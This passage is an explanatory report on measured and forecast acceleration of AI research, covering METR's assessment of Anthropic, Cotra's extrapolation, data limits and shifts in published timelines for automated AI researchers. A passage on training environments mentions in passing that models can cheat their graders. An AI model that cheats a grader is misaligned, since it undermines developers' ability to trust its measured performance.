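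Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute can fall by no more than half. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the part that limits it.

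Revenue creates a second, slower feedback loop. Better models bring in revenue, which a company can spend on chips and data when they are in short supply. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their 15% threshold, which makes the threshold a little too strict for a company whose revenue is growing quickly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November. thezvi quotes the main findings, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's summary in German.

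METR saw more of a leading developer's research than any outside group had before. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and records of how its algorithms and use of data had improved. METR also saw staff surveys, each team's code output and spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive and excluded certain topics from the interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

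The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

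Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. METR's researchers disagreed about the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project share this conclusion.

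METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, perhaps 80% according to the AI Futures Project's November forecast. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's statement in April that the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos Preview came from human research. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), somewhat less than the full doubling.

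People still direct the work and AI mostly assists them, but METR saw some signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in data, algorithmic progress, training compute or compute for experiments. But it warned that it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

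Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions freely and state where they rested on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, especially since much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

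Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction.

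| The acceleration may be larger because | The acceleration may be smaller because |
|---|---|
| some growth rates have risen further in recent months | causes other than AI may have contributed more |
| AI is taking over more research tasks | AECI concentrates on checkable tasks |
| AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects | Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow |

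An unusually slow start would inflate the measured acceleration, which is the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher than its scores from those years suggest, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5. A slow start would also help explain why Epoch AI's public index shows no similar change. That index tracks the best model from any company, so a company that is catching up can improve much faster than before while the index rises at its usual pace. The difference is also partly because METR counted three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released.

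### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report a far larger gain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about six times for Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls.

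METR treats such self-reports cautiously. In its 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

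Estimates also depend on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People may use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much. Respondents put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so the trend is upward even if the levels are wrong.

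Anthropic's staff had earlier reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one possible meaning of this, which is that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

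Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have still made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This inference, which others at METR dispute, assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In a Cobb–Douglas function where code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles research output. If the AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, output rises only about 1.6-fold.

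### What the developers measure

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI carries out. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, rates each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

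thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two measurements support almost any curve, though. An S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would pass 90% in February 2027. The index also measures how involved AI is, not how much faster the research goes. A team could let AI lead a quarter of its tasks and gain little if people still had to do the slowest ones.

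Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration have risen along with the index. thezvi reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. According to KSL, METR reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report in a second report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

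The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After METR's report, McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a separate company analysis within weeks.

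OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. Its system card for GPT-5.5, like Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, instead reports how well the model does on research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Both models date from April 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, one would expect this pattern before a growth spurt, with AI far ahead on some parts of the work and weak on others that the company also needs. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

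### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew a much stronger conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold and that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger gain for researchers.

Her reasoning follows the steps of the 100-hour calculation in reverse. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to provide the whole acceleration. That requires algorithmic progress to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but she uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

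She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months of this, the gain in labour is now around tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain staff reported.

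The estimate depends heavily on her assumptions. The table repeats her calculation with the growth rates from Kwa's model but without the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall progress compared with the old pace | Labour gain needed if *a* = 1/2 | If *a* = 1/3 | If *a* = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 times | 6.7-fold | 17-fold | 117-fold |
| 3 times | 18-fold | 73-fold | 1,300-fold |

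Kwa's forecasting model puts the weight of labour at about a fifth. If labour caused all of the acceleration, that weight would imply that Anthropic's researchers are already 117 times as productive, which is hard to believe, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Labour may matter more than Kwa thought, which would strengthen the feedback loop and bring his forecast date forward. Or something else may have caused much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input, and Anthropic could have increased it.

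Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". As models improve, researchers get faster, so the next improvement comes sooner. How soon depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. The next table uses invented cases in which Anthropic starts at twice its old pace and stays at each new pace until the next doubling.

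| Progress needed for each doubling, in years at the old pace | First three doublings take | Pace becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each time | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| 2 each time | 21 months | 24 months |
| 2, then half as much again each time | 28 months | 48 months |
| 2, then twice as much each time | 36 months | never |

No real company could reach an infinite pace, but the table shows how far the cases diverge from the same starting point. Anthropic's pace doubled in a year when it made about as much progress as two years at its old pace would have brought, so the second row is the simplest extrapolation. One doubling isn't enough to tell whether the next will take the same amount of progress or more.

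The pace could also stop rising. With the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the loop can more than double the rate of progress and then level off, which is compatible with METR's finding. The extrapolation is also weaker because METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, and those may not repeat. The match with the 12-fold figure adds little support, since METR finds such self-reports hard to interpret and Cotra's estimate could easily have been several times higher or lower.

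Some evidence also supports her view. Some growth rates had risen further by the time METR finished, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. The time needed to train new models doesn't seem to slow progress seriously either, since Anthropic completed three unreleased models within about four months. The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts earlier after the assessment.

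METR's evidence is much better support for the claim that AI development has already sped up than for any particular date for superintelligence. It also covers only well-specified tasks at one company. If AI speeds up only the kinds of research that a program can check, a shortage of research taste would soon limit Cotra's loop.

### What the loop does to the data shortage

Research can partly relieve a shortage of text or training environments, so AI that speeds up research also eases the data limit on its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of the same data, in which case data might never become a bottleneck.

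The effect can be large because demand for text depends on growth in training compute, which AI has not sped up at Anthropic. Suppose developers get 1.5 times as much out of each token every year. If demand for text would otherwise grow 2.4-fold a year, it then grows only 1.6-fold. Starting from the largest datasets of 2024, developers would exhaust Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable stock in about seven years instead of four. If AI doubles the pace of these improvements, developers get 2.25 times as much out of each token every year, and the stock would last more than 50 years.

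Such improvements probably can't continue that long. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, training several models and averaging their predictions helped at most about as much as having five times as much text, however much compute they assumed. METR's finding of no data bottleneck also covers only the next 12 months, and Epoch AI's median date for using up public text is 2028, so a developer could have enough data now and still run short soon afterwards.

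AI could also ease the limit on training environments by helping to build them, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most environment-building tasks. Agents could improve quickly at this work, because developers can test whether an environment runs and whether a model can cheat its grader. It is harder to test whether practising in the environment makes a model better at choosing research projects.

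Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI's progress in the narrow skills that improve algorithms could keep accelerating while a lack of good data holds back its broader skills. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development needs only the narrow skills. This uneven progress would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher more than an Automated Coder.

If a forecasting model already assumes that AI greatly speeds up its own development, a forecaster who adjusts the model's results by hand for data limits should make a smaller correction, because researchers with AI's help would also work on the data shortage faster. This doesn't apply when the missing data concern skills that AI can't yet help to teach.

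## How published medians moved from 2025 to 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project all moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. The last column of the table separates new evidence about AI from changes to the forecasting model, the definition or the forecaster's judgement.

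| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Greenblatt | full automation of AI research | start of 2033 | somewhat after the start of 2033 | no large jump from reinforcement learning (RL) or bigger training runs | evidence |
| Dec 2025 | Lifland | superhuman coder, then Automated Coder (AC) | 2030 | mid-2032 | new model, allowance for mistakes and data shortages | mostly model, also definition |
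| Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 2028 | Dec 2030 | new model | mostly model |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 | mid-2028 | faster time-horizon trend, lower required horizon | evidence and judgement |
| Apr 2026 | Lifland | AC | early 2032 | mid-2030 | faster time-horizon trend | mostly evidence |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | full automation of AI research | after the start of 2033 | about two years earlier | faster progress, more help from AI | evidence and judgement |
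| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | mid-2028 | Nov 2027 | new ways to anchor the model, comparison with *AI 2027* | model and evidence |
| Aug 2026 | Lifland | AC | mid-2030 | Jan 2030 | new ways to anchor the model | mostly model |
| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | evidence |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland | SAR | about 2030 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | evidence |

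### Greenblatt after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. He thought the best model might have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August if companies scaled up RL and got larger training runs to work well. When GPT-5 came out that month, no model had reached eight hours, although companies had greatly scaled up RL and trained several models much larger than GPT-4.

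In his revised forecast, published with Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, so progress was about 50% faster than usual. But he noted that a single jump with OpenAI's o3 could explain this, and that progress since then had been close to its old pace. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

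At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach one month four years later, in mid-2029. Greenblatt thought it would then take about two more years to automate research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates put full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits the probabilities he published.

| Full automation of AI research arrives | Greenblatt, start of 2025 | Greenblatt, August 2025 |
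|---|---|---|
| before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| from 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| in 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

The largest change is in the first row. Greenblatt thought full automation within three years had become about half as likely. To reach it by the start of 2029 on a steady trend, AI would need an 80% horizon of one month by about the start of 2028, which requires a doubling every 96 days. He gave this roughly a 25% chance. AI would then have to automate all the remaining research engineering and research within a year, which he also thought unlikely. If the chance of that was below one half, this route contributes less than 12.5%, so some of his 15% must come from other routes, such as a breakthrough that makes progress faster than the trend.

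Greenblatt's estimate for 2033 fell by only five points, partly because a year of fairly fast, steady progress makes it more reasonable to extrapolate the trend for a long time. However, he gave more weight to the absence of the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible.

A reader objected that Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI may have designed it to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Epoch AI's later estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 supports this. The objection makes GPT-5 weaker evidence about the returns to pretraining, but Greenblatt's doubling times covered every major model of the year. He was also cautious about RL, because nobody had yet seen it scale for long enough to be confident about its returns.

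New models soon did better than he had forecast. He had expected a 50% horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028, which implies about five hours in February 2026 if horizons double every 170 days. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, although five hours was just inside the estimate's confidence interval.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a clearer mistake. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now estimated it was about 20 times as long, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Ramez Naam calculated a much larger gap, 33-fold, for an 80% success rate.

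Evidence about RL probably moved Greenblatt's forecast in both directions. In 2025, scaling up RL brought less than he had thought possible. In 2026, models did far better than he had expected on tasks that are easy to check, which are the tasks where RL works best.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update pointed out that Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved about two years earlier since his GPT-5 post. The reader calculated that the newer trend, in which time horizons double every 125 days, would move the date of a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability only about six months earlier, to February 2029. Greenblatt replied that he also expected AI to speed up research more than he had before.

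His estimates also shifted during that discussion. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but after going through his numbers again he decided he was close to Lifland, with a somewhat earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. He attributed the change mostly to thinking more carefully and said his views were not very stable.

### Why the December 2025 dates were later

The AI Futures Project made its largest shift to later dates when it replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the old and new models by running each with every parameter set to Lifland's median. The old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The paper attributes the five-year difference to the following causes.

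| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Including the compute needed for experiments | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this clearly came from a new measurement, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters had assumed. Even that figure leaves out some encouraging evidence, because Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well at the 50% level. The two years in the first row mostly come from correcting problems in the old model, which didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find and had a bug that made AI's help with research grow too quickly before the milestone.

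The delay also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version without a superexponential trend gave September 2028, which makes the delay only three and a quarter years, so the project describes the change as three to five years.

Lifland's own median moved less than this because he had never fully trusted the old model. When that model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, he gave 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In December 2025 he gave mid-2032 for AC. The dates are two and a half years apart, but AC is an easier milestone, so his estimate for the same milestone must have moved by more than that.

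The new model's median for AC was 2029. Kokotajlo still intuitively expected an earlier date, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He added a year to the model's median, partly out of caution and partly because he expected progress to slow once RL took up most of the training compute. He also had private information pointing to earlier dates, and he expected to move his forecast earlier within one to three months. A forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction usually has reason to make part of that revision immediately, so some of the April shift may have been overdue.

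### Separating the causes of the April 2026 shift

In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The starting dates are slightly earlier than those in the project's December post. Both forecasters' TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR revised its task suite and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo, but not Lifland, had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one.

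The update doesn't give the effect of each change, but a simple extrapolation shows roughly how they compare. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, which is about 12.6 doublings short of three working years (6,000 hours).

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Time needed from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 60 months |
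| 1 year | 4 months | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 19 months and the lower requirement by 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. The resulting dates are later than Kokotajlo's because he expects a superexponential trend, which would also make both effects smaller. Lifland moved his forecast about as far as Kokotajlo did without changing the required horizon, so the faster trend was probably the main cause of both revisions.

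The shorter doubling time is partly evidence and partly judgement, because the forecasters had to decide how much of the recent speed would last. The lower requirement is harder to classify as either. Kokotajlo lowered it because Opus 4.6 impressed him, but no test had measured what horizon an AC would need.

In December Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends, especially the time horizon, kept their pace, and that he would treat a fourfold or larger rise in AI revenue during 2026 as further evidence for short timelines. By April both looked likely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Because he had set these conditions in advance, the direction of his April shift, at least, is more convincing than if he had chosen his reasons afterwards.

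The forecasters gave less weight to statements from AI company staff who expected automated research even sooner. They still considered these statements some evidence, because if nobody at the companies believed in an early date, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

### Measuring progress against *AI 2027*

The project also checks the quantitative predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), as their dates pass. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any speed-up from AI, they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

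By August they estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the increase came from newer data, but the project had also removed older predictions from the comparison and changed how it estimated AI's help with research. The earlier figure also depended on the method, because averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%.

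A pace below 100% could result from how the scenario was written, even if AI is progressing as fast as the forecasters expected. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter argues that a scenario written by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event will tend to be too fast. Suppose each of two stages has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. One year is the most likely length for each stage, but the two together are most likely to take four years and have only a 16% chance of taking two.

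### Small changes in August

The AC forecasts from August had very different ranges, even though their early ends were close together.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These figures come from the August update by Lifland and colleagues, which included Brendan Halstead's first forecast with his own parameters. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he reduced to 60% because 70% seemed too confident.

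Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier since April, and Lifland's about five. The main change was that the model now also used coding uplift and revenue to estimate when an AC would arrive. Kokotajlo then moved the model's date another month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*.

There was new evidence too, but much of it concerned what happens after AC. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which shortens the forecast time from AC to SAR. Halstead also took the results as a reason to expect AC sooner, because if human-level taste is closer than expected, human-level coding might be too. But showing taste on checkable tasks may be easier for AI than choosing a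 research direction whose value takes months to become clear.

In August, the project clarified that its dates assume no government slowdown. This could also have made the dates earlier, even if expectations about the technology had not changed. The effect on the August medians is unclear because some of the forecasters were already excluding such slowdowns.

### The November revision

The largest move based on new evidence came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues concluded that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. An SAR can also do all the coding, so their expected dates for AC must now be no later than their dates for SAR.

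METR's assessment of Anthropic was the most important reason for the change. The forecasters took it to mean that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
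| Extrapolate the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures for how much research AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line estimate is useful because it doesn't assume that AI will speed up research any further. If Anthropic's recent pace continues, SAR still arrives during 2027, whatever caused the acceleration. Its weakness is that it depends on a fairly short recent period and on a judgement about how much research taste an SAR needs.

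The forecast in the last row changed because of new evidence, while the model's equations and parameter ranges stayed the same. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. These simulations tend to reach SAR quickly because they have a strong feedback loop or AI that already has good research taste. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the acceleration in those simulations was less steep than in most of the others.

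However, an unlikely observation can mean that the model is wrong. If fewer than one in twenty-five of Kokotajlo's simulations reached the observed speed-up, the forecast now depends on a part of the model he had considered improbable. The forecasters looked for a mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They warned that the post might contain modelling errors because they had written it quickly, but thought these were very unlikely to change the overall result.

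The agreement between the methods gives only limited support for the date, because most of them use information from Anthropic and all of them depend on how fast AI has recently improved. METR's estimate is also uncertain. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

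thezvi argues that forecasters should have moved earlier, because Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's access to internal data made the claim more credible, but part of the November shift probably reflects evidence that had been public since September. Naam objects to the new dates for a different reason, the gap he sees between benchmarks and real work.

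### Panels, surveys and company forecasts

Surveys of larger groups have produced much later dates, usually for harder milestones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when AI would reach that level.

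*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that researchers also gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability. The survey came before the first reasoning models, so its dates don't account for the gains that RL has brought since. The same post cites a combined forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

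Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that things they expected within six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

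This is a reason to discount the latest dates, since people who underestimated progress over the last 18 months may also be underestimating it for the next few years. But a forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that research will be hard to automate. Eighteen months is also a short period for comparing groups, especially if one unexpected improvement raised many of the scores at once.

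In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt's group was sceptical of that date. "Powerful AI" is a far broader milestone than AC or SAR. Even after the November revision, the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI, its closest equivalent, only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

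### How often data limits and RL are the stated reason

Among the revisions in the table, only Greenblatt's in August 2025 rests mainly on direct evidence about pretraining and RL. He moved his forecast later because larger training runs and much more RL had not produced the jump in ability that he had considered plausible.

Data limits and RL also appear in the December 2025 forecasts, but they account for little of the movement. A major reason for Lifland's manual adjustment was unknown mistakes in the model, and he expected data shortages to delay AC only "a bit". Kokotajlo added a year for several reasons, one of which was his concern about RL. Neither issue is among the four causes of the model's five-year delay.

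The AI Futures Project did not give data shortages or RL as a main reason for any of its 2026 revisions. Lifland listed data bottlenecks again in August, but he had already allowed for them in December. That allowance affects his median but doesn't explain any change in it since December.

RL had a much larger effect through the fitted trend. In December, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, partly because companies couldn't keep scaling RL at the same pace. By April he had seen no slowdown, and he shortened his doubling time to four months. In the simple extrapolation, that change alone brings the forecast forward by 16 to 19 months, which is more than the year he had added by hand in December for RL and all his other concerns. But four months without a slowdown is weak evidence against one expected within two years. If the slowdown is only delayed,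 the 2026 medians are too early because of the faster trend.

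## Why small changes of judgement move a median by years

Four months without a slowdown helped bring Kokotajlo's forecast forward by more than a year. Medians move this easily because they depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Forecasters also often assign so little probability to the years around the median that a small change in confidence moves it a long way.

### How much easier each doubling gets

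In the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, or *d*, determines whether the effective compute needed to double the time horizon falls with each doubling. In his February 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that changing *d* could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049.

If the first doubling takes a certain amount of growth in effective compute, the second takes *d* times as much, the third *d*² times as much, and so on. For *n* doublings:

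total growth = growth for first doubling × (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

When *d* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of growth and the trend is exponential. When *d* is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of growth. When *d* is above 1, the trend gradually slows.

The table shows how long it would take to reach an AC if effective compute grew steadily, the first doubling took 5.5 months and the 80% horizon started at one hour. Kokotajlo requires a horizon of one working year for an AC. In December 2025, Lifland required 125 years, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog.

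| *d* | One working year (about 11 doublings) | 125 working years (about 18 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 38 months | 47 months |
| 0.92 | 41 months | 53 months |
| 0.96 | 50 months | 71 months |
| 1.00 | 60 months | 99 months |
| 1.05 | 78 months | 154 months |

Lifland's median for *d* is 0.92. Replacing it with 1 adds about a year and a half under the lower requirement and almost four years under the higher one. The delay can be longer in the full model, where compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so late doublings take even longer.

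The effect also depends on the other settings. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that with Kokotajlo's settings, a plain exponential delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the date was 2030.

### titotal's critique and the reply

Past time horizons can't determine *d*. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger and computational physicist titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by ignoring some of the data for plausible reasons. On these curves, a superhuman coder arrived anywhere from within a year to never.

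The project's second 2025 model had a similar problem. The forecasters began by fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve was already almost flat, which implied that AI would never reach the human level. titotal didn't believe this result either. The ceiling of an S-curve is very hard to estimate until growth has clearly begun to slow.

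titotal also objected to the superexponential curve itself. In the original model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still had a median of 2035.

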